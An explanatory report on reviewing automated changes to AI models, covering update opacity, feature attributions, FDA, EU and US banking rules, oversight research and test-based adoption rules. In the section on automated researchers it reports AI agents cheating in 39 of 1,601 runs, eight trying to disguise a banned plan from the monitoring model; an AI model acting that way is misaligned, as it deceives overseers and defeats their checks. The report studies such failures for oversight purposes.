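# Justification reports for automated model changes, and whether explanations improve human decisions

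## What is a justification report for an automated model change?

A justification report for an automated model change is a document for the reviewer, the person who must approve or reject a change that software has made, or proposes to make, to an AI system in use. It describes the change, the reasons and evidence for it, and its risks. The change can affect the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn an input into an output), the threshold that turns a score into a decision, the written instructions that guide a language model, or the tools and workflow around the model. Version A is the system before the change, and version B is the system after it.

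Proposals for such reports often include an explanation of the model itself, such as a list of the inputs that version B relies on more than version A did, because nobody can read millions of weights. Almost no experiments have tested whether these explanations make people who review model changes more likely to decide correctly. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, chiefly ones in which people make decisions with an AI system's advice, and it applies only partly to reviewing model changes.

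### Kinds of automated change

The most familiar kind of automated model change is scheduled retraining, in which software refits a model on newer data at set intervals, such as every month. Models can become less accurate because of dataset shift, which Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes as a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital replaces its records software, or wealthier families move into the district, and a diagnostic model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. Some operators retrain in response to a trigger instead. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a monitoring program that compares incoming data with the training data and starts an investigation, a retraining or a rollback once the divergence passes a set limit. At the extreme,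 models are updated continuously, with new data routinely fed back into them, which leaves a reviewer no obvious moment to step in.

Threshold adjustment does not change the model's weights. Suppose a bank's fraud detector blocks payments that score above 0.8, and software lowers the limit to 0.7 after a wave of fraud. Payments that score between 0.7 and 0.8 are now blocked although their scores have not changed, and an explanation of the scores would look the same before and after.

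Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a smaller set of examples, to change some part of its behaviour. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built a software agent that fine-tunes language models with minimal human intervention, to reduce failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias. In direct weight editing, software computes a change to the model's weights and applies it without training on examples. One such technique, refusal-direction editing, relies on the finding that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely determines whether the model refuses a request.

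Other changes don't alter the model's weights. An agent, a language model that acts through software tools, behaves differently when a person or program rewrites its instructions. A program that tunes a customer-service agent might add an instruction allowing refunds of up to £50 without approval, or connect the agent to a tool that issues refunds. Ferrario and Hatherley also count changes to data pipelines, interfaces and oversight procedures if they affect the outputs or how people should interpret them.

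### AI systems that propose fixes to models

Until recently, the software behind most of these changes followed a fixed procedure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let the software choose the procedure too, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which the AI company Anthropic released in August 2026. They built automated researchers from the company's language model Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them to repair ten failures in smaller open models, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests).

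Five automated researchers work on one failure in parallel. Each reads a shared survey of the literature, proposes a training method, trains the target model for about half an hour on one processor and sends the result to a separate evaluator, then starts again, for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark *b* the evaluator computes the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

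It combines three to five benchmarks by their geometric mean, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve on even one of them. It also disqualifies a method if the modified model does clearly worse than the original on any of three general-ability tests. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on another benchmark that the automated researchers never saw.

Twenty-eight human researchers, each with up to eight hours, contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of search on average. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted once and could not iterate, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the maximum of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value. The results do support the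 claim that software can now supply plausible fixes in bulk, at about $4 an hour in computing charges, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. The approach is also not limited to small models. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions on an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the measured safety gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, stands at 72%.

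The main study produced 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required each automated researcher to write a "mini-paper" before training. It covers the motivation, related work, training objective, data and configuration, and includes declarations that the method obeys the rules. The system freezes the text before any result exists, so the researcher can't invent reasons afterwards. A monitoring model then compares the mini-paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the text omits a detail needed to reproduce the run.

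This is a working example of perhaps half a justification report. It explains what the change is and why someone would make it, but by design it contains no results, and another AI model gives the approval. These omissions matter because Anthropic acknowledges in its own summary that accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The writer of a justification may also try to mislead the reviewer. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and eight of those involved an attempt to disguise a banned plan from the model that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method.

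### A lender's credit model, and four possible outcomes

An invented lender illustrates the more ordinary case that most reviewers face. Its credit model estimates an applicant's chance of default from five facts: income, existing debt, missed payments in the past two years, time in the current job, and postcode. The lender declines anyone whose estimate exceeds 10%. Each month, software retrains the model on recent loans and, if the new model predicts defaults better on test data, proposes it as version B. A risk manager reviews version B, which goes into use only if she approves it.

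Suppose version B relies less than version A on missed payments and more on postcode. This may be a sound response to a real change, such as the closure of a large employer, that has made where applicants live useful for predicting default. It may also be the result of corrupted data. Perhaps the credit bureau that supplies the payment records changed its file format in March, and the lender's software has read every blank entry since then as zero missed payments. Version B would then have learned from these records that missed payments hardly matter. Accuracy on the test data can rise in both cases, because the test data come from the same months.

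The reviewer's decision therefore has four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer approves version B | Reviewer rejects version B |
|---|---|---|
| The change is sound | Correct: the improvement goes into use | Wrong: version A stays and keeps ageing |
| The change is faulty | Wrong: the fault reaches applicants | Correct: the fault stops here |

Overreliance means accepting an AI output or proposal that is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct ones and rejecting wrong ones, and an explanation helps only if it makes reviewers do this more often. It isn't enough for the explanation to make them feel better informed, work faster or be more willing to approve.

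Overall accuracy can improve even as a reviewer approves more faulty changes. Suppose she reviews 100 proposals, of which 90 are sound and 10 faulty. Without explanations, she approves 81 of the sound ones and 5 of the faulty ones, so 86 of her decisions are correct. With explanations, she approves 88 sound and 9 faulty, so 89 are correct, but four more faulty models are used to make loan decisions. Any test of explanations therefore has to count wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately. Researchers also need to know which changes are faulty, which in practice usually means planting defects on purpose (seeded faults).

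Approving a faulty change does further harm if it leaves people believing the problem is solved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this harm in automated safety research. It distinguishes a research programme whose developers know they have found no solution from one whose outputs look compelling but contain critical errors that nobody detects, so the developers fail while believing they have succeeded. The paper presents an argument about research on future AI systems, not a measurement, but the same reasoning applies to the lender. A risk manager who rejects version B knows that she still has an ageing model, whereas one who approves the corrupted version has no reason to keep looking.

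### Update opacity

A woman applies to the lender in February and again in April with identical details. Version A put her chance of default at 8%, but version B puts it at 13%. The lender now declines her, and nobody there can tell her why the answer changed.

Hatherley calls this update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a system cannot say why, in general, the current version produces output *y* from input *x* when a previous version produced a different output *z* from the same *x*. He treats it as a subtype of inference opacity, which is the inability to say why a single version of a model produces *y* from *x* at all. Training opacity is a separate difficulty, the inability to say how the training data produced the weights.

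One might answer that none of this matters if version B is demonstrably reliable, because a person can justifiably accept a reliable system's outputs without understanding them. Philosophers call this view computational reliabilism. Hatherley replies that reliability depends on where one measures it. A model can do better across the population but worse for a local community or a patient group, and a better average does not show that the new output is right in a given case. This is a good argument against relying on a single accuracy figure, but a weaker argument that reviewers need explanations, since a lender could also respond by testing the model on each group separately.

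Another objection is that human experts also change their minds, often without telling colleagues. Hatherley replies that one can ask a colleague why, that small changes in data can drastically alter a model's behaviour, and that one model may affect millions of decisions. A justification report is partly an attempt to provide the explanation a colleague would give if asked.

According to Ferrario and Hatherley, "saying why" requires only enough understanding to identify the basis of the difference, communicate it and act on it, not a complete causal account of the update. They describe three ways the information can fail to reach the person who needs it. It may not exist, because the lender kept no copy of version A's training data and nobody can make the comparison. It may be inaccessible, because it sits in an engineering log that the risk manager cannot open or arrives after her deadline.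 Or she may have it but be unable to absorb it, because it is too long, too abstract or too technical. They point out that a loan officer gains nothing from hearing that an overnight retraining shifted a model's weights.

More record-keeping and wider access help with missing and inaccessible information, but they also increase the amount someone must read. For this reason, Ferrario and Hatherley reject disclosure of every change and look for a threshold instead. They are mainly concerned with people who use a system's outputs day to day. A reviewer has some advantages over these users, because she has both versions and the standing to ask questions, but she can still fail to absorb what she receives.

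### What happens when nobody explains an update

The experiments on unexplained updates are early and concern users. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make decisions after seeing an AI system's recommendation. They showed that an update that makes the AI more accurate can make the human and AI together less accurate. With experience, people learn where they can trust a system and stop checking it there, so if version B makes new errors in those places, people miss them.

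Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, which is the fraction of cases version A got right that version B also gets right. Suppose version A is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and version B on 930. If version B is right on only 855 of the original 900, compatibility is 0.95. Version B gets 30 more cases right overall, but it makes 45 new mistakes on cases where users had good reason to rely on the system. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard learning algorithms do not produce compatible updates. They proposed a retraining objective that penalises new errors, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. By Hatherley's account of this work, the harm can be temporary, because team performance returns to its earlier level as users relearn the system, and the risk lies in the period before it recovers.

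*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice when a model has changed. In the study, 252 online participants each did eight searches for matches to Civil War portraits. For each search, the software randomly picked one of two facial recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. The newer model was much better on the researchers' own benchmark, with average precision of 0.79 against 0.41. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.87% of the time, about what guessing would give. They reported a change in 57% of the comparisons where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it had not.

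The better model improved participants' results only slightly. They found 62.6% of the true matches on screen with the newer model and 56.1% with the older one, while their precision (the share of the matches they declared that were real) stayed at about 81%, and the rate of false matches did not differ significantly. Yet they rated the newer model as more accurate, and their odds of declaring a match were 46% higher when they used it. The comparison is harder to interpret because the older model returned 378 results per search on average and the newer one 20, so participants also faced different amounts of material. Mohanty and colleagues did not preregister the study.

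Their second study is closer to a reviewer's situation, because the participants knew there were two versions. Ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical portraits, could switch between the same two models for two weeks in 2023, and learned only that one of them was "new". Seven of the ten generally favoured the new model, but the verdicts on individual photos were more mixed, with 54 for the new model, 27 for the old one and 19 for both. The participants disagreed about how the models differed. One thought the new model focused on facial hair, another on eyes and nose shape, and a third decided it was reading words written on the photographs. Some felt the old model was slower, though retrieval times were identical.

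The study of ten enthusiasts using two face-matching models is weak evidence about risk managers, especially since none of the participants had to approve anything. It does suggest that labeling a change "new version" and letting the reviewer try it out is an easy but poor substitute for a report. The participants were experienced users who had both versions and two weeks to try them, yet they gave incompatible accounts of what had changed. Neither study gave participants an explanation, so we don't know whether one would have helped.

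### What a feature attribution explains

The explanation most often proposed for a report like the lender's is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. For the applicant whom version B declined, an attribution might show that her postcode raised her estimated risk of default, her income lowered it, and her time in the job made little difference. It is easy to confuse what these scores describe, because the same kind of bar chart can represent quite different things.

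An attribution for a single output covers one applicant and one version of the model. It suits a loan officer who has to explain a refusal. An attribution for a whole model summarises many applicants, typically by averaging, and indicates what the model relies on overall. Averaging can hide changes, so the summary may stay the same even if postcode comes to matter more for half the applicants and less for the other half.

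A reviewer choosing between two versions needs the attribution difference, which is version B's attribution minus version A's for the same input. Hatherley argues that ordinary explanations cannot reduce update opacity because they cover only the current version. He says users need a "bi-factual" explanation of why one thing happened in one case and something else happened in a similar case. He found little work on producing such explanations, and expects them to have the same weakness as existing methods, which approximate a model's reasoning and may rationalise it. The concern is faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output.

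Even a perfectly faithful attribution difference would show the lender's risk manager only that postcode now counts for more and missed payments for less. It would look the same whether the cause was a factory closure or a broken data feed. To tell which, she would need to know what happened to the payment records in March.

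## What do current rules require, and what is the report for?

Someone may be required to tell the lender's risk manager what happened to the payment records in March, depending on where the lender operates and what kind of system it runs. US medical and banking regulators, the European Union and California have all written rules relevant to changes to AI systems. Each set of rules covers some of what a justification report would contain, but none requires evidence that the document helps its reader decide correctly.

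### Medical devices in the United States

Companies need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of medical device, and a significant change to a device can mean applying again. This process is poorly suited to software that a company expects to retrain every few months, so the FDA lets companies describe future changes in their original application, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's current advice on writing them for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The advice is not binding, and the previous edition (2024) left companies free to take another approach if it satisfied the law.

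A plan has three parts. The description of modifications covers what the company intends to change, the modification protocol covers how it will develop, validate and introduce each change, and the impact assessment covers the likely effects. For software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the description might limit changes to retraining on images from new camera models. The protocol would specify where the new images come from, who labels them, which tests version B must pass and how clinics will learn of the update. In the impact assessment, the company might weigh the benefit of supporting more cameras against the risk of missing disease in photographs from older ones.

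So the FDA reviews a report about changes that have not been made yet. When the company retrains the software the following spring, its own staff check version B against the protocol, and the FDA does not examine that version before clinics use it. This works well for routine changes with measurable effects. It protects less against a fault like the lender's, because the company wrote its tests before anyone knew what would go wrong with the data. None of the three parts explains why the new model's outputs differ from the old one's, or includes evidence that such an explanation would help the employee who signs off on version B.

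### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law and places its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Akhtyamov's *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) notes that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A lender that built its own model and used it on European applicants would therefore be a provider. The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force that month, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

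Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change reopens that assessment if it is a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) says that changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation that Annex IV prescribes.

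The lender could use this exception much as a device company uses an FDA plan. It would describe monthly retraining in its original documentation, set limits on how far performance may move, and approve each version B internally. The corrupted version would probably pass, because its accuracy on the test data rose. One could argue that it is still a substantial modification, since nobody planned to train on blank entries misread as zeros, and the Act sets requirements for data quality. But the lender would have to know about the error to make that argument, and a justification report is meant to supply that knowledge.

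*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) turns the Act's technical requirements into a checklist for developers. The requirements include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and information that lets the organisation using a system interpret its outputs. Annex IV also calls for a description of the system's general logic and main design choices. The Act therefore comes closer than the FDA's guidance to requiring an explanation of model behaviour, but that explanation covers the system as it stands rather than the difference between two versions.

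The same is true of the Act's provisions on people. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its outputs and overrule them. This requirement covers people who supervise a system in use. It doesn't specifically help the risk manager choose between versions, and it doesn't require the lender to measure whether its overseers succeed. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the organisation that made it. The woman whom version B declined in April could ask why the lender refused her, but she would have no comparable right to learn why version A had accepted the same details in February.

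Ferrario and Hatherley regard this as the main gap in the Act. A provider may recalibrate a model, or retrain it in a way that shifts its performance for one group of people, without triggering a new assessment, even though the change can affect how much users should rely on the outputs. They would add thresholds within the permitted range, so that providers would have to tell users about some changes that don't require a new assessment.

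Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose language model. The builder of such a system is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. If the supplier then updates the model, the builder acquires a version B that it did not propose and cannot fully describe.

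### Banks in the United States

On 17 April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance that had applied, with additions, since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes the old document, known as SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it had also withdrawn its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management.

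The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, so it would apply to the lender's credit model if the lender were a large American bank. The agencies advise banks to validate a model before first use and to base the timing of later validations partly on how often and how much the model changes. Validation involves examining the model's design, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it in use. The text mentions measures of interpretability once, as one option, along with comparison to other models, for examining the design when reviewing the underlying theory is impractical. A bank may therefore include a feature attribution in its validation but does not have to, and the agencies do not ask whether the attribution improves the validator's judgment.

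Other parts of the guidance would help the risk manager more. Developers' tests may include a critical assessment of the quality and relevance of the data, and someone who compared April's payment records with February's could have noticed the sudden rise in applicants with no missed payments. Comparing predictions with outcomes would also reveal the fault, but later, because borrowers take months to default. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force a change. These qualifications are sensible, but a risk manager with all three could still approve the corrupted version.

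The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI because both are new and changing rapidly. If an AI agent proposes an edit to a conventional credit model, the guidance therefore covers the model but not the agent. Banks must decide for themselves how to govern the excluded systems, and the agencies plan to ask for public comment on the subject.

Akhtyamov argues that supervision of this kind depends on having a version with an owner, a test result and an approval, and that an agent which continually modifies itself leaves none of these to inspect. He proposes keeping the model's weights fixed and letting software edit only the agent's instructions, its use of tools and the way its components fit together. Each change can then be shown as a comparison of two texts, with a cause and a test attached, and anyone can reverse it. He acknowledges that the agent cannot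 learn anything that such edits cannot express. Even a reviewer who reads every word of a changed instruction may not foresee how a language model will respond to it. No supervisor has reviewed his proposal.

### Developers of the largest models

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them, and the largest developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to explain why the modified version behaves differently, and because the report goes to the public at release, it does not help anyone decide whether to approve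 the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concerns frontier developers, so neither law applies to a lender retraining a model with five inputs.

### Three purposes of a report

These rules seem inconsistent partly because a report on a model change can serve different purposes. It can help the reviewer make a better decision, leave a record for anyone who investigates later, and make whoever proposes the change do certain work before the proposal can go forward.

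A report can fail at one of these purposes and succeed at another. Suppose the lender's risk manager skims a 40-page report in May and approves the corrupted version B. The report has not improved her decision. But in November, an auditor investigating a rise in defaults finds a page in it that lists the source files and the rule for handling blank entries. He traces the fault in a day and lists the applicants it affected. Or suppose the lender's form requires an engineer to state how the software treated missing values. She finds the error while checking and withdraws the proposal before the risk manager sees it.

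Each purpose needs its own evidence. To find out whether reports improve decisions, researchers have to compare reviewers who receive them with reviewers who don't, and experiments on related tasks give little reason to expect a large benefit from explanations on average. A report is useful as a record if an investigator can reconstruct what happened from it. If requiring reports imposes discipline, fewer faulty proposals should reach the reviewer. Disappointing experiments on decisions therefore do not settle whether a regulator should require reports, but they do weaken the case for including an explanation, because an inaccurate account of what drives a model would mislead a later auditor as easily as the risk manager.

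Requiring a justification also imposes discipline differently when software writes the proposal. An engineer may take more care because she has to put her name to a claim, but a retraining program has no reputation to protect. Requiring it to justify a change achieves little unless something compares the justification with the change, as the monitoring model did for Chen and colleagues. The requirement still puts pressure on the people who run the program, because they must keep the data and version A to report on them.

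### Records that make a process reviewable

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) makes the fullest argument for the record. The paper bases its approach on English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. A court generally asks whether an official followed a proper process, for instance by considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the official reached the right answer. The law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons, yet courts have still been able to review life-and-death decisions. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that people can hold an automated system to account in much the same way, mostly without explaining how the model works.

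A process is reviewable, in their sense, if the organisation keeps the technical and organisational records needed to assess it. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and identify what to record in each. For model building, the records include where the data came from, which alternatives the developers tried and dropped, and which managers approved the result. They stress that records must capture what people did, since written procedures often differ from daily practice.

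Cobbe and colleagues criticize model explanations because problems often begin outside the model, as they did at the lender. They would have developers document, among other choices, how they fill in missing values and when they change the format of the data. A record of those two things in March would have pointed to the fault in the payment data, which an attribution difference could not do.

They also recognise that an organisation can record too much. An investigator given every record may miss the important ones, and detailed logs about applicants create a privacy risk. Information should therefore be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the person who will judge the process. A report for the risk manager may need to differ from a file for a court. Incomplete records are also risky, because they can lead an investigator to look for a problem in the wrong place.

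Cobbe and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it, so there is no measurement of how often such records lead investigators to the cause of a failure. They also concede that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them. Akhtyamov identifies another limit for systems built on a language model hosted by another company. Investigators can use a tamper-evident log to prove which instructions the operator changed and when, but they can't use it to reproduce the system's behaviour on that day if the supplier has since altered the model.

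### Material changes by public agencies

A lender or government department that retrains a model every month cannot prepare a full file each time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a way to decide which changes need one. It focuses on US federal agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Each agency would keep a dossier on any AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, data, test results and monitoring, and include a log of every retraining or other change, with the reason for it. Routine updates would need only a log entry.

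A "material" model change would require more. The agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact. Caputo lists four kinds of effect that could make a change material:

- Outcomes: the system approves or denies claims at a substantially different rate, or the results shift between protected groups.
- Reasoning: different factors drive the outputs.
- Populations: the system becomes less accurate for one group, even if it improves overall.
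- Architecture: the agency replaces the type of model instead of retraining the existing one.

He argues that a change that alters the standard an agency applies is legally an amendment to its rules, whatever the agency calls it, and that amending a rule already requires a public process. A change in a model's reasoning also matters to people outside the agency. Suppose a model for disability claims relied mainly on applicants' work history and, after retraining, relies on medical evidence. The share of successful claims may stay the same, but an applicant now needs different documents. She therefore has a reason to want the change explained, whether or not the explanation helped the official who approved it.

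To detect such shifts, Caputo suggests running both versions on a fixed set of test cases and comparing their internal activity. This resembles an attribution difference, but the result would only trigger a fuller review, and nobody would have to treat it as a justification. At the lender, the sharp fall in the weight on missed payments would have triggered a review, which would then have had to find the cause. The method would be of little use if harmless retraining often produced shifts of the same size, and Caputo offers no data on that.

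Caputo is wary of explanations as a basis for approval. If courts asked agencies to explain AI-assisted decisions in the traditional way, he expects they would get after-the-fact rationalisations, which would show little except that an agency "can tell a good story". He would have courts ask whether the agency had properly audited its system, including through independent verification. If it had, courts would presume that the technical side of its action was reasonable, and challengers could rebut that presumption by identifying a specific flaw. The presumption is meant to encourage audits, because agencies that skip them would face more sceptical judges. No court has adopted this proposed doctrine. Caputo admits that it will fail if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems, in which case the dossier would only add paperwork.

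### When required oversight does harm

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a requirement can be harmful and not just wasteful, a possibility that the arguments for records and discipline leave out. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that assign a role to human overseers. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that a person can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and does not simply defer to it.

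Green first claims that people mostly cannot do this. They defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to verify it, and when they overrule it, they often make the result worse. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. There are exceptions, including a study he mentions in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors.

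Green's second claim is that ineffective oversight still reassures people, which lets institutions adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court has done nothing about its errors.

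Oversight also shifts blame to the overseer. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, the lender's risk manager is the obvious person to blame for the corrupted data because she signed off on version B, even though other people designed the pipeline and set a schedule that allows an afternoon for her review.

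Green's objection applies only partly to the risk manager. He defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, such as whether to release one defendant. She reviews model changes once a month, can order tests and has version A for comparison. Green argues that oversight fails partly because institutions adopt algorithms for predicting better than people, then ask those same people to check the predictions. This argument is weaker here, because she can ask where the payment data came from without being better than the model at predicting defaults. His point about reassurance and blame applies to her fully, since it depends only on whether others believe her approval means something.

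Green's remedy is itself a justification report. An agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would have to justify it in writing, starting with whether the use is acceptable. He thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, should be off limits however accurate the technology becomes. The agency would then have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision does not depend too much on individual discretion. If it plans to rely on human overseers, it would also have to show that they can do the job, through experiments with lay people and then with practitioners. It would keep monitoring this oversight once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could proceed. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology.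 He found no existing policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment.

Green doubts that better design will be enough to make oversight work, though he accepts that the question is open and notes that people do better in some experiments when they have to commit to a preliminary judgment before seeing the algorithm's advice. He adds that even perfect oversight would lend respectability to uses that are unjust in themselves. Caputo proposes monitoring reviewers for over-trust. An agency could audit a random sample of their decisions and look for officials who never overrule the system, or who approve cases faster than anyone could read them. This would expose a reviewer who approves everything, but not one who rejects a tenth of proposals and picks the wrong tenth. Detecting the second kind of reviewer requires a test that uses proposals with known faults.

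Delay is a more serious objection. Caputo describes how well-meant procedures accumulate until an agency needs three years and 700,000 public comments to revise a single air-quality limit. Green writes about the decision to adopt an algorithm. His process would be unworkable if it applied to every monthly retraining, and version A would become more outdated while each review was under way. A materiality threshold like Caputo's would help by reserving the full process for changes that alter outcomes or reasoning.

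Green's demand for evidence also suits a private lender, even though it has no city council to approve its report. Before counting the risk manager's approval as a safeguard, the lender would have to show that she can tell sound changes from faulty ones with the documents and time she gets. If she can't, it would have to rely on other controls, such as automatic checks on incoming data, and stop citing her signature as proof that someone had checked the change.

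## What test results would justify an automated change?

Automatic tests are the most obvious control besides the risk manager's signature. Most software that changes AI systems already uses them, usually keeping the new version if it scores higher than the old one on the same test cases. This rule is reasonable for a single change that someone had a good reason to propose, but it works badly when software proposes hundreds of changes and tries them all on the same cases.

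### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Every test score depends partly on luck, because the test cases are only a sample and a language model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Suppose software tries 20 changes to the lender's model, none of which has any real effect, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will look almost 4 points better than version A, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

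*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often a higher test score leads software that edits its own instructions to adopt edits that don't help. Small language models answered school-level questions while another model proposed one edit to their instructions each round. The software kept an edit whenever the score rose on the same 40 questions. A separate set of 120 questions, not used in that decision, showed whether the edit had helped. When no real gain was available, the software still adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on the separate questions. The weakest model ended up 4.9 points worse. In other runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal was known to bring a large improvement. Even then, 30% to 42% of the adopted edits did not help. Testing on 120 questions will mislabel some edits, but too few to explain these rates.

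A higher average can also conceal losses. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit a document of working instructions, using four language models and five benchmarks. Under the keep-if-higher rule, adopted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of previously solved cases, depending on the benchmark. The paper's replacement rule compares the versions case by case. Version B's wins must outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain, and the share of broken cases must stay below a cap. Eight wins and no losses would qualify, but five wins and three losses would not, because a fair coin tossed eight times gives five or more heads 36% of the time.

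This stricter rule cut the share of broken cases from 42.8% to zero for the model DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a benchmark of office tasks. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a rule that rejected every change would also break no cases. The stricter rule also produced the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, which is more persuasive.

A test can show an improvement while missing losses it doesn't measure. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant for Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputer users. The assistant asked too many clarifying questions, so the team revised its instructions and replayed 288 real queries. With one language model, the number of clarifying questions fell from 145 to 101. But it also fell to 128 when the team reran the old instructions, so 17 of the 44 fewer questions were not due to the revision.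 With the new instructions, the assistant also answered when it should have asked in nine cases, up from four in the rerun. A test that counted only clarifying questions would have missed this increase and exaggerated the improvement.

The scoring method can also be at fault. Many AI outputs have no answer key, so developers often use another language model to grade them. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that this model may give a new version higher grades because of its style. Suppose the lender uses one language model to write its refusal letters and another to grade them for clarity. Version B writes longer, warmer letters and gets better grades, although applicants understand them no better. Testing more letters would not help, because the same bias would affect each grade.

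### An admission rule

Akhtyamov would let software edit only an agent's instructions, tools and components, and he sets two conditions for adopting an edit. Both require a pool of past cases with known correct answers.

The first condition concerns the type of error that the change is supposed to reduce. Let *n* be the number of cases in the pool where that error is possible, *b* the number that version A got wrong and version B gets right, and *c* the number that version A got right and version B gets wrong. Then:

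gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

variance = (*b* + *c*) / *n*² − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*³

lower bound = gain − 1.96 × √variance

The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the gain must be above zero. The variance grows with the number of cases that changed, so the interval is wider for a version that fixes 30 cases and breaks 10 than for one that fixes 20 and breaks none. Both have a net gain of 20 cases, but the first has the smaller lower bound.

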